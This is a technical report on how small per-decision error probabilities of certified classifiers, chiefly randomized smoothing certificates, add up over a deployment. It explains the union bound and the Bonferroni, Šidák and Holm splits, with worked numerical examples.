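# Error budgets for classifiers used many times: Bonferroni splitting, alpha-spending and lifetime guarantees

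## What does a certified decision promise?

A classifier is a program that gives each input a label from a fixed set, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit" for an image. A certified decision is a label that comes with a guarantee and a stated bound on the probability that the guarantee is false. Researchers developed many of these guarantees to defend against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input too small for a person to notice but large enough to change the label.

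The stated probability covers one decision. A deployed classifier makes many, and the small chances of error add up, so an operator who wants a guarantee for the whole deployment needs a total error budget and a rule for dividing it. Statisticians developed most of these rules, including the Bonferroni correction and alpha-spending, for testing many hypotheses at once. All of them start from the bound on a single certificate, so we first need to establish what that bound means.

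Suppose an operator will use an image classifier a million times. With each label, the classifier issues a certificate that no small change to the image would alter the label. It does so by randomized smoothing, which runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the image. The version described here is from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

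### From an image to a certificate

The operator starts from a trained classifier f, the base classifier, and chooses a noise level σ. Together these define a smoothed classifier g: g(x) is the class that f returns most often when every pixel of x receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose f returns the top class on these noisy copies with probability p_A, and p_A is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns the same class on every input whose distance from x is less than

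R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes).

The reasoning behind the formula is geometric. When an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies also moves by d, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. How much of its share the top class loses depends on f. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it uses the worst case, in which f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that case, the top class's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

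For a neural network nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the certifier estimates it from samples:

1. It makes 100 noisy copies of the image, runs f on each, and takes the most frequent class as its guess at the top class.
2. It makes 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many of them f assigns to the guessed class. The copies have to be new, because the first batch already favours whichever class won it.
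3. It turns the count into a lower bound on p_A with the Clopper-Pearson formula, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution. Roughly, the bound is the smallest p_A under which a count this high would still turn up with probability α, where α is the error level the operator has chosen.
4. If the bound is above one half, the certifier puts it into the formula for R and returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

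With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 copies fall in the guessed class. The raw frequency of 0.99 would give a radius of 1.163, but the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is about 0.989, so the certifier returns a radius of about 1.145. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by its full range of 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

The certificate is useful even when the operator never sees the original image. If someone altered the image by less than R before it arrived, the original lies within R of the version received, so g gives both the same label. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, call a certificate sound if, whenever it approves an input, the label is the same throughout the permitted set of changes. A sound certificate need not approve every input whose label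 is stable under those changes, so an abstention is not evidence that an attack exists.

### What the level of 0.001 refers to

Cohen and colleagues used α = 0.001 unless they stated otherwise. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes that level, with 100,000 samples, as standard practice, but *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023), whose method adds noise only to randomly chosen parts of the input, used 0.01.

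α limits the probability of a false certificate, taken over the certifier's own random noise. A false certificate is a class and a radius within which g does not always return that class. If the certifier runs repeatedly on the same image and classifier with α = 0.001, each run has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning one. This can happen only if the classifier assigns the guessed class to an unusually large share of the noisy copies, so that the lower bound lands above the true p_A. The image can come from anywhere, even from an attacker, provided that the certifier draws fresh noise for each query and the attacker cannot know the noise in advance. Zargarbashi and colleagues include this condition in their threat model.

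The true chance of a false certificate is often lower than α. Voráček points out that the Clopper-Pearson bound, though called "exact", is conservative because a count of copies can take only whole values, so for most values of p_A the bound fails less often than α allows. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is at most about 0.99993, which it reaches when all copies agree. A false certificate is therefore impossible for any image whose true p_A is higher than that. Even when the bound overestimates p_A, the certificate may still be correct, because a real network is rarely the worst-case f of the proof. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier for which g returns the same label everywhere, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

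The level limits how often a run of the certifier produces a false certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are false. If two classes are almost tied on an image and the first 100 copies point to the wrong one, the procedure stays within the level by abstaining in at least 999 runs out of 1,000, but every certificate it does issue is false. Abstentions and second attempts on the same image therefore count toward the operator's million decisions. According to Voráček, 100,000 inconclusive samples use up the failure budget, so the standard method has none left for another test.

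There is also a limit on what anyone can check afterwards, because the certificate concerns g, which nobody can evaluate directly. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) makes this point in discussing a reported attack on smoothing certificates. Suppose a critic finds an image inside the certified radius that gets a different label from a vote of noisy copies. The vote may not match g's label at that image, so the critic needs a confidence bound there as well to refute the certificate.

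### Three quantities that share the name "error"

The probability of a false certificate is easy to confuse with two other numbers, partly because papers reuse the same Greek letters for all of them. In the smoothing literature, for example, δ is usually the attacker's change to the image and ε is the noise. From here on, α is a certificate's error level, ε is a classifier's error rate and δ is a calibration test's failure probability.

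The error rate ε is the fraction of queries that a fixed classifier gets wrong. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted 708 errors on 10,000 test images, so ε was about 7 percent. A smoothing certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so it can still hold when the classifier mislabels a photograph.

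Cohen and colleagues measured both how often a procedure misreads g and how often its answer is wrong. They ran a companion procedure that predicts g's label without giving a radius, again at α = 0.001, on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Because g cannot be evaluated exactly, they used a vote of 100,000 noisy copies as the reference for its label. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, the procedure returned a label that matched g and was correct on 69 percent of the images. On another 30 percent the label matched g but was wrong, and on 1 percent the procedure abstained. The proportion of images on which it misread g was 0.00 to two decimal places. Treating 0.001 as the chance of a wrong answer would therefore have understated that chance by a factor of about 300.

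A guarantee about ε itself introduces the risk of calibration failure. The usual method is to test the finished classifier once on labelled examples and compute an upper bound on its error rate. The bound can be false if the sample is unrepresentative by chance, and δ is the largest allowed probability of this. The classifier mislabelled 81 of Gogulapati's 1,000 calibration images. At δ = 0.05, the Clopper-Pearson formula gives an upper bound on ε of about 9.7 percent.

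Researchers often apply the test to a classifier that may decline to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that takes a trained network, a confidence score, a target error rate and δ, and searches for a score threshold above which the answers meet the target. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) states a guarantee of the same form, that the error rate among accepted answers is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample.

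The error limit and δ can then both be 5 percent but mean different things. Gogulapati asked for at most 5 percent errors among accepted images and also set δ at 0.05. The first figure limits the share of accepted images that are wrong in the long run, while the second limits the chance that the operator, relying on the calibration sample, is wrong about that share. Gogulapati notes that neither applies to any single image. The rule based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, accepted 84.82 percent of the test images and got 2.05 percent of those wrong.

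Smoothing can give a false guarantee at any image, so an operator planning a million decisions faces that risk a million times. A calibration test carries the risk only once, before deployment. Its bound on ε is either true for all million queries or false for all of them, as long as the classifier and population stay the same. The error rate ε is separate from the risk that the bound is false. If ε is 7 percent, the operator should expect about 70,000 wrong labels in a million, however confident anyone is in the estimate.

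Some published guarantees fall between these categories. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the slow part of smoothing with a quick test tuned on calibration images, which cuts the certification step from 1,950 runs of the network to one. They also call their level α, and set it at 0.05 in their ImageNet comparison. But their α bounds the fraction of inputs that the quick test approves even though an attacker has changed the label, averaged over future inputs and possible calibration sets. Some kinds of image can fail far more often than others, and the average for a particular calibration set can exceed 0.05, so 0.05 is not the error level of each certificate.

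### Certificates without sampling

Some certificates have zero probability of being false because they are calculated exactly, without sampling. For example, a classifier that separates two classes by the sign of w·x + b has a flat boundary, and the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the distance is 20/5 = 4, so no change to x shorter than 4 can alter the label.

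For neural networks the counterpart is formal verification, in which an algorithm uses the network's weights to prove that the label is constant around x. Exact verifiers always determine whether it is, while conservative ones may fail to certify an input that is safe. Smoothing can also be done without sampling. Voráček describes how, if the noise can take only a few values, the certifier can run f on x with each of them and compute p_A exactly.

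A deterministic certificate has an error level of zero, so even a million of them add nothing to the lifetime total, provided the assumptions of the proof hold, including correct software and arithmetic that matches the mathematics. The main drawback is that deterministic methods are more limited in what they can certify. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. In the more recent comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, at a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, smoothing certified the correct label on 56 percent of images and a verification method on 35 percent, though the two used different network architectures. Operators of large networks therefore often accept an error level above zero, and then have to track how it adds up over many decisions.

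### From one certificate to the whole deployment

Let N be the horizon, the number of certified decisions over the deployment, and let F_k be the event that the k-th certificate is false. The error level α_k is the largest allowed probability of F_k, given everything that happened before decision k. The lifetime error probability, which statisticians call the familywise error rate, is the probability that at least one of the N certificates is false. The lifetime budget B is the largest lifetime error probability the operator will accept, for example 0.01.

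A single false certificate among a million breaks the lifetime promise, even if its radius was only slightly too large and no attacker ever altered the image.

The tool that connects the α_k to B is the union bound:

P(at least one of F_1, …, F_N occurs) ≤ P(F_1) + … + P(F_N) ≤ α_1 + … + α_N.

To prove this, let M be the number of false certificates. M is never negative and is at least 1 whenever any certificate is false, so the probability of at least one false certificate is at most the expected value of M. That expected value is P(F_1) + … + P(F_N), because expectations add whether or not the events are independent. Each P(F_k) is at most α_k because it is an average, over all possible histories, of probabilities that are at most α_k.

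When two certificates are each false with probability exactly 0.001, the chance that at least one is false depends on how the failures are related. It is 0.002 if they never coincide, 0.001999 if they are independent, and 0.001 if they always coincide. The bound is 0.002 in every case, so the operator can quote it without knowing which one applies. This is useful because successive images may be near-copies of one another or may come from an attacker who adapts to earlier answers.

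Error probabilities also add within a single certificate. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) adapts a classifier's certificate to a modified version of that classifier. The method estimates p_A for the original classifier and how often the two classifiers disagree on noisy copies of the input. If the first estimate fails with probability at most α and the second with probability at most α_ζ, the new certificate has confidence at least 1 − (α + α_ζ). If both are set to 0.001, the certificate contributes 0.002 to the lifetime sum.

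*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) applies the bound across certificates but uses ε and δ differently from this report. In the paper, ε is the level of each of K certificates and δ is the total. If Kε ≤ δ, the probability that any of the K certificates is false is at most δ. In this report's notation, the operator keeps the lifetime promise with any levels that satisfy α_1 + … + α_N ≤ B.

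## How does a small error probability add up, and when is the guarantee empty?

The simplest choice is to give every certificate the same level, as Cohen and colleagues did with α = 0.001. After N decisions the levels sum to Nα, which eventually exceeds any budget.

### The same level, N times over

With a constant level, three quantities describe the risk that builds up over N certificates.

The union bound limits the lifetime error probability to Nα, however the errors depend on one another.

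If the errors are independent and each certificate is false with probability exactly α, all N certificates hold with probability (1 − α)^N. The lifetime error probability, which is the probability that at least one certificate is false, is therefore 1 − (1 − α)^N. For small α this is very close to 1 − e^(−Nα).

The expected number of false certificates is at most Nα, again under any dependence. The union bound has the same formula, but it is uninformative once Nα reaches 1, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound on the expected number remains informative beyond that point, because a count can exceed 1.

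For α = 0.001 the three compare as follows:

| Certificates (N) | Union bound on the lifetime error probability | Lifetime error probability if errors are independent | Expected false certificates, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 500 | 50% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 693 | 69.3% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100% | over 99.99% | 10 |

If errors are independent, at least one false certificate becomes more likely than not after about 0.693/α decisions (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). After 1/α decisions, the probability is about 63 percent for any small α.

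When Nα is small, the union bound is close to the error probability under independence, exceeding it by at most (Nα)²/2. For ten decisions at α = 0.001, the union bound is 1 percent and the probability under independence is 0.996 percent. An operator with a lifetime budget of 0.01 can therefore issue ten certificates at this level whether or not the errors are independent. The difference matters only for large budgets. At B = 0.5, the union bound allows 500 certificates, while assuming independence allows 692.

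The figures for independent errors are also upper limits whenever each certificate, at error level α, has at least a 1 − α chance of holding regardless of earlier outcomes. These chances multiply, so all N certificates hold with probability at least (1 − α)^N. Randomized smoothing with fresh noise for every query meets this condition, even when the images resemble one another.

The same formula appears in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026), which is about language-model agents that run statistical tests and that their developers keep updating. A validator checks each update before deployment. If every proposed update is bad and each independently passes the check with probability η, at least one of G updates passes with probability 1 − (1 − η)^G, which approaches 1 as G grows. With η = 0.005, this probability first exceeds one half at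 the 139th bad update.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, derives the equivalent result for a regulator who withdraws AI systems and readmits them after a new audit. He describes running the same test at the same level for each re-entry as the de facto practice, and concludes that it controls nothing across re-entries.

### When the bound stops helping

The union bound supports the operator's lifetime promise only while Nα ≤ B, or equivalently N ≤ B/α. Once N reaches 1/α, the bound is at least 1 and is vacuous for any operator, because no probability can exceed 1.

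With α = 0.001 and B = 0.01, the bound exceeds B at the eleventh decision and no longer supports the promise. It becomes vacuous at the thousandth. At 500 decisions, it still rules out a lifetime error probability above 50 percent, which might satisfy someone with a much looser budget. Over a million decisions, the sum would reach 1,000, and the bound would have been vacuous for 99.9 percent of the deployment.

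Both thresholds are proportional to 1/α, so a level ten times smaller lasts ten times longer. But any positive constant level makes the sum exceed 1 after finitely many tests, so it gives no lifetime guarantee to a system that must keep testing indefinitely. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, raise this problem for robot controllers that engineers train in simulation and test before each deployment. In their experiments, they allowed the whole sequence of tests a total error probability of 0.075. If they had allowed each test 0.075 instead, the sum would have passed 1 at the fourteenth test.

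The sharper limit of 1 − (1 − α)^N is always below 1, so it is never strictly vacuous. But with α = 0.001 and 10,000 decisions, it excludes only lifetime error probabilities above 99.995 percent.

### What a vacuous bound leaves open

A vacuous bound places no limit on the lifetime error probability, which may still be low. If the operator knows only that each of N certificates, taken by itself, is false with probability exactly α, the lifetime error probability can lie anywhere between α and the smaller of 1 and Nα. It cannot be below α, because the first certificate alone is false with that probability. Where it falls in this range depends on whether the errors tend to occur together.

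For a fixed error probability per answer, the lifetime error probability is lowest when all the errors coincide. Suppose 1,000 users submit the same photograph. The certifier processes it once, with a probability of exactly 0.001 that the certificate is false, and returns the stored answer to everyone else. The 1,000 certificates are then either all true or all false, so the lifetime error probability is also 0.001. The union bound over the 1,000 answers gives only the vacuous limit of 1.

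If the certifier instead draws fresh noise for each request, and each certificate has a 0.001 chance of being false, the lifetime error probability rises to 63 percent. The expected number of false certificates is one in both cases. With fresh noise, about 92 percent of deployments contain two or fewer false certificates, whereas with a stored answer either none are false or all 1,000 are.

If the first certificate is false, every stored copy is false too, so the copies do not each have an error level of 0.001 in the strict sense. The operator should treat them as a single certificate and count it once against the error budget. Reuse therefore handles repeated inputs without using more of the budget, but a false certificate from one unlucky run goes to every later user who sends the same photograph.

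The probability of at least one error reaches its upper limit, the union bound, when at most one error can occur. Suppose a certifier takes its noise from 1,000 prepared batches and uses each batch once, in random order. Exactly one batch would produce a false certificate, and it would do so for any image in the queue. Each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving that batch, so the probability that a false certificate has occurred is exactly 50 percent after 500 decisions and 100 percent after 1,000.

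This arrangement is contrived, since something has to spread the errors out so evenly. Clusters of errors are easier to imagine. For example, the 1,000 decisions might concern 100 photographs, each submitted ten times, with the service storing its first answer to each photograph and reusing it. The classifier then runs only 100 times, and if those runs are independent, the lifetime error probability is 9.5 percent. An operator who knows how the service stores its answers can claim that lower figure, but one who knows only the error probability of each decision has to quote the union bound.

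### Why errors may accumulate more slowly

Even with independent noise, the calculation above assumes that every certificate is false with the full probability α. In deployment, this probability may be much smaller for most inputs.

This is clearest when the operator needs only a fixed radius. Let σ = 0.5 and let the certifier approve an image if its bound supports a radius of at least 1.0. With 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, approval requires about 97,870 copies to agree on the guessed class. For simplicity, take a classifier with a flat boundary, so that an image's true radius is its distance from that boundary:

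- If the true radius is above 1.0, an approval is always true.
- If it is just below 1.0, a false approval has a probability of about 0.001.
- If it is 0.98, the expected count is 97,500. That is about 370 short of the requirement, or 7.5 standard deviations, and a false approval has a probability below one in a trillion.

Only images in a very thin band below the required radius carry a risk close to the stated level.

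More images are at risk if the certifier reports the largest radius that each count supports, as in the standard method. An image with a true radius of 0.98 can then receive a certificate for a slightly larger radius, with a probability close to α. But images far from the boundary are still safe, because the certified radius has a maximum, reached when all the noisy copies agree. With σ = 0.5, 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the maximum is about 1.91, so an image whose true radius is 3 cannot receive a false certificate. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls such images "under-certified".

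The exponent in 1 − (1 − α)^N should therefore count only the decisions in which a false certificate is possible. If only 100 of 1,000 images are close enough to the boundary for that, the lifetime error probability is at most 9.5 percent instead of 63 percent. In the formulas for repeated approval, deVadoss likewise counts only the re-entries of systems that fail too often to deserve approval. He assumes that each has a failure rate exactly at the limit, although a worse system would pass less often.

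The realistic number of false certificates may be well below Nα, but an operator can rarely turn this into a stronger guarantee. That would require a proven limit on the number of borderline inputs users will send in the future, and an attacker could send them deliberately. Without such a limit, the guarantee has to cover the case in which every input is borderline.

A second reason is that a false certificate need not cause harm, so a promise that no certificate will ever be false is stricter than a promise that none will ever cause harm. Tangri and Calliess make this distinction in a remark titled "Bound failure is not safety failure". Their test computes an upper bound on a controller's expected cost, for example from entering hazardous areas, and approves the controller for deployment only if the bound is within a fixed limit. The error level is the allowed probability that the true cost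 exceeds the bound. If the limit is 25, the bound is 20 and the true cost is 22, the bound is false but the controller is still safe to deploy. If the test rejects the controller, a false bound has no effect. A harmful deployment requires a bound within the limit and a true cost above it, which means the bound is false, so a harmful deployment is at most as likely as a false bound.

Suppose a certificate claims a radius of 1.145 for an image whose true radius is 1.10. The certificate is false, but an alteration smaller than 1.10 still cannot change the label. The error causes harm only if someone alters the image by between 1.10 and 1.145, in a direction that crosses the boundary, and the changed label affects something that matters.

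The operator could try to account for how often a false certificate leads to harm. If at most one in a hundred did, 1,000 decisions at α = 0.001 would produce at most 0.01 harmful false certificates on average. But the certifier provides no evidence for the one-in-a-hundred figure, which depends on how often people attack the system and what happens when they succeed. The operator has to establish both separately.

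### Why an average tolerates errors that a promise does not

Cohen and colleagues checked how much false certificates might have distorted their results. They reported the share of test images for which the certifier returned the correct label and a radius above some value r. This share may be too high, since some of the certificates it counts may be false. For the check, they certified 500 ImageNet images with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, so the expected number of false certificates was at most 0.5. The probability of at least one false certificate was at most 50 percent by the union bound, and at most 39 percent given that the noise was independent from image to image.

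They then calculated a lower bound on the true share. An image that does not deserve to count, because g mislabels it or is not stable out to r, gets counted with probability at most α. The average number of such mistakes among m images is therefore at most αm. To allow for an unlucky batch, they used Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to rise above its average. If Y images pass, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true share is at least

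(1/(1 − α)) × (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

With ρ = 0.001, the difference was so small that the two lines on the paper's graph almost overlapped. At a radius of 0.5, for instance, the paper reported a certified share of 49 percent for this noise level, and the formula reduces it to 48.0 percent. The correction removes about five of the 245 images that passed. That is roughly ten times the expected number of mistakes, because the bound has to hold with 99.9 percent confidence.

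A larger test makes the correction smaller. If 49 percent of images passed, the lower bound would be 48.8 percent with 10,000 images and 48.9 percent with a million. But the probability that at least one certificate is false can increase with the number of images, and at 10,000 it can already exceed 99.99 percent.

One false certificate changes an average over m images by only 1/m, and the expected share of false certificates stays at or below α regardless of m. Ten false certificates among 10,000 images would lower the certified share by 0.1 percentage points. A guarantee that no certificate is false fails if even one is, and each new decision adds another chance of a false certificate. The small correction therefore supports the reported accuracy, but it does not show that all 500 certificates were true.

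### A service with 350 billion decisions a day

Large services can reach these thresholds very quickly. As an example of how many decisions one classifier system can make, Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, scans over 350 billion apps a day according to Google (2026), or about four million per second.

Suppose each scan came with a certificate at an error level of one in a billion, a million times stricter than the usual 0.001 for smoothing. After a billion scans, which the service would reach in about four minutes, the union bound on the probability of any false certificate would reach 1 and guarantee nothing. An operator with a lifetime error budget of 0.01 would exceed it in about two and a half seconds. Over a full day, the expected number of false certificates could be as high as 350.

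Scan volume also grows during a deployment. A year earlier, Google (2025) reported more than 200 billion scans a day, and at that rate the same guarantee would have lasted about seven minutes. Because Play Protect scans every app on each device with Google Play Services, many of these scans examine the same app on different phones. If one stored certificate covered all identical copies of an app, each distinct version would count against the error budget only once, and the guarantee would last longer than four minutes.

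## How does an equal (Bonferroni) split of the budget work?

If the operator knows that the deployment will need N certificates, the simplest way to stay within a lifetime error budget B is to give each certificate the error level B/N. These levels add up to B, so by the union bound the probability of any error over the deployment's lifetime is at most B, however the errors depend on one another. Statisticians call this rule the Bonferroni correction.

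With a budget of 0.001 and a million decisions, each certificate gets a level of 0.001/1,000,000, or one in a billion. The 0.001 budget for the whole deployment is the level usually given to a single smoothing certificate.

An operator who doesn't know how the errors depend on one another cannot safely raise the common level above B/N, because any higher level could break the guarantee if the certifier resembles the one with prepared noise batches.

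### A slightly larger level for independent errors

If the errors are independent, all N certificates hold with probability at least (1 − α)^N. Setting this equal to 1 − B and solving for α gives the Šidák level:

α = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/N).

For B = 0.05 and N = 1,000, the Šidák level is 0.0000513, about 2.6 percent higher than the equal split's 0.00005. For small budgets and long horizons, the relative increase is roughly B/2, so at B = 0.001 it is only 0.05 percent.

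The Šidák level is also valid under some kinds of dependence, but *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) notes that it requires no negative dependence, in which one error makes another less likely. With B = 0.05 and two certificates, the Šidák level is 0.02532. If the two errors never occur together, the probability of at least one is 0.05064, which exceeds the budget. A certifier that draws fresh noise for every query avoids this problem, but one that computes several certificates from the same noisy copies may not.

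### Holm's method for a batch

Holm's method can certify more than the equal split under any dependence, but it needs to see all the evidence at once. It applies to yes-or-no claims fixed in advance, such as "the guessed class has a share above 0.75". The evidence for each claim is a p-value, which is roughly the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed if the share were only 0.75. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value valid if, whenever the claim is false, the p-value is at or below any number c with probability at most c. The method has four steps:

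1. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with B/N, and certify that claim if the p-value is no larger.
3. Compare the next with B/(N − 1), the one after with B/(N − 2), and so on up to B for the last.
4. At the first p-value above its level, stop and abstain on that claim and all the remaining ones.

With B = 0.04 and four claims, the equal split certifies one claim and Holm's method certifies three:

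| p-value | Level under the equal split | Level under Holm's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01 (certify) | 0.01 (certify) |
| 0.012 | 0.01 (abstain) | 0.0133 (certify) |
| 0.018 | 0.01 (abstain) | 0.02 (certify) |
| 0.300 | 0.01 (abstain) | 0.04 (abstain) |

The higher levels still keep the probability of certifying any false claim at or below B. Let N₀ be the number of false claims. By the union bound, the probability that any of them has a p-value at or below B/N₀ is at most B. Otherwise, all their p-values are above B/N₀. When the procedure reaches the first false claim, it has certified only true ones, so at least N₀ claims remain and the current level is at most B/N₀. This claim's p-value is above that level, so the procedure stops without certifying a false claim.

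Holm's method ranks the p-values, so it is unsuitable for decisions that the operator has to issue one at a time. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, point out that such procedures need every p-value in advance and that reapplying them as the list grows can change past decisions. Suppose B is again 0.04 and the first three p-values are 0.012, 0.3 and 0.5. Holm's method certifies the first claim, because 0.012 is below 0.04/3. If a fourth claim arrives with a p-value of 0.6, the first level drops to 0.01, which is below 0.012, and the operator would have to withdraw a certificate that someone may already have relied on.

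### Certifying every pixel of an image

Holm's method suits the pixels of one image because they arrive together. Fischer and colleagues applied it to segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Their street scenes measured 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so each image required about 2.1 million tests. They set a threshold τ in advance. Every pixel whose top class was shown to have a share above τ received the same radius, σ Φ⁻¹(τ), and the other pixels received no label. They allowed a total error of 0.001 per image, so all the certificates on an image are true with probability at least 99.9 percent, and the whole image can count as one decision in a lifetime budget.

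The correction is small for so many tests. With τ = 0.75 and 100 noisy copies, a single pixel tested at 0.001 needs 89 copies to agree, and it needs 98 when the 0.001 is split equally among 2.1 million pixels. Many pixels reach 98 because the network labels the middle of a road or a building the same way almost every time. In the best result with these settings, the certified accuracy was 88 percent and the method abstained on 6 percent of pixels. The same network without certification was 89 percent accurate.

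Fischer and colleagues used Holm's method for these results, but its advantage over the equal split was mostly negligible and at most 2 percent. Holm's levels rise too slowly to help much. For example, a pixel with 97 agreeing copies passes only if more than 77 percent of the pixels in the image have at least 98. In their synthetic tests, however, the advantage grew with the number of outputs.

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) reports a similarly small gain from Holm's method in choosing among policies that suppress false alarms in intensive care. The method admitted more policies in 108 of 432 cases and changed the selected policy in 51. It never made certification possible where the equal split had not, and the largest improvement in average false-alarm suppression was 0.87 percentage points. Raising the total error allowed from 5 to 10 percent made certification possible in a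 few more runs but weakened the guarantee.

Holm's method is also a poor fit for certificates that report the largest radius the data support. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many outputs are certain to survive a single altered input. This calculation works best with a separate bound for each output, and the paper computes each of the n bounds at α/n. As an alternative, it proposes ranking the outputs by their counts and computing the bounds at α/n, α/(n − 1) and so on up to α.

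Holm's proof does not cover this alternative. In the proof, the levels can rise because the claims already certified were true and so carried no risk of error. A bound calculated from the data can be false for any output, so each bound adds its own risk. If two outputs have shares so far apart that their ranking almost never changes, their bounds can fail with probabilities of up to α/2 and α, and the probability that at least one fails can reach about 1.5α.

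Valid confidence bounds that match Holm's decisions exist, but they are often uninformative. Brannath, Kluge and Scharpenberg (2024), in *Informative simultaneous confidence intervals for graphical test procedures*, explain that unless the method accepts every claim, the bound for an accepted claim adds nothing to the claim. A pixel on which all 100 copies agreed would still get only the bound of 0.75. They quote a draft European Medicines Agency guideline that recommends simple methods such as Bonferroni-corrected intervals in this situation. Their own method gives informative bounds but loses some of Holm's extra acceptances.

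### Splits within a single decision

Classifying one image can also require several bounds. The formula R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) allows for the possibility that all the remaining probability belongs to one rival class, so it needs only a lower bound on p_A. Cohen and colleagues also gave a formula that uses p_B, the share of the strongest rival:

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, the simpler formula certifies nothing, while this one gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5. But the certifier does not know in advance which rival class is strongest. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, therefore bound the share of each of the C classes with error probability α/C, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α.

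In the deployment with a million decisions, a classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have to divide its level of one in a billion again, leaving one in a trillion per class. The stricter level lowers the bound on p_A, so the simpler formula sometimes gives the larger radius. In most of the experiments by Bojchevski and colleagues, the all-class version was still better.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, warn against dividing α by two just because only two classes appear in the formula. Their certifier picks the leading class from the same counts that it uses for the bounds, so any class could be the leader, and one whose count is inflated by chance is more likely to be picked. Dividing by two is enough if the certifier picks the leader beforehand from a separate batch and uses the highest upper bound among all the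 rivals. The certificate can then be false only if the leader's lower bound is too high or the true strongest rival's upper bound is too low.

Delattre and colleagues reduce the number of bounds by grouping the less likely classes. A preliminary batch of samples identifies the leader and the runner-up, and the remaining classes form a third group. If this group has more votes than the runner-up, the procedure moves some of its classes into groups of their own. New samples then give one bound per group, which is valid for every class in the group because no class's share can exceed the group's total. With three groups, each bound gets α/3 instead of α/1,000.

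### Unequal shares

The union bound requires only that the levels sum to at most B, so the operator can give some decisions higher levels than others. In a weighted Bonferroni split, decision k gets the level w_k B, where the weights w_k add up to 1.

Suppose 1,000 of the million images will come from a camera at a railway crossing, and the operator particularly wants certificates for those. If the operator reserves half of the 0.001 budget for them, each gets a level of one in two million, 500 times the equal share. The other 999,000 images each get about one in two billion, half the equal share.

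A larger share makes it easier to get a certificate or a larger radius, but allows a higher probability that the certificate is false. If a false certificate at the crossing would be especially harmful, the operator should give those images a smaller share instead. The weights may depend on anything known before the certifier draws its noise, including the image itself, but not on the resulting counts. The operator also has to cap the number of images that receive the larger share, or the shares could add up to more than B.

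### A horizon fixed in advance

Every level depends on N, so the operator has to fix N before issuing the first certificate. Robertson and colleagues note that in many applications nobody knows the total number of tests in advance.

After N decisions at B/N, the budget is used up. The operator can then stop issuing certificates and return labels without them. The operator can also declare a new budget for a second period, which keeps a separate guarantee for each period but raises the limit over both to 2B if the budgets are equal. A third option is to continue at the same level and acknowledge that the overall limit is growing. In the example with a million decisions and B = 0.001, the limit would be 0.0015 after one and a half million decisions and 1 after a billion, which guarantees nothing. Recalculating B/N with a larger N does not restore the original guarantee, because the certificates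 already issued have used the whole budget.

If the operator guesses N ten times too high, the guarantee still holds. With a forecast of ten million decisions and an actual total of one million, each certificate is allowed an error probability of one in ten billion instead of one in a billion, and 90 percent of the budget goes unused. The radius is somewhat smaller, or the classifier abstains slightly more often. With 100,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.5, for example, the largest possible radius falls from about 1.77 to 1.75. A guess ten times too low is worse because the budget runs out after a tenth of the deployment, so a high N is safer when the operator is unsure.

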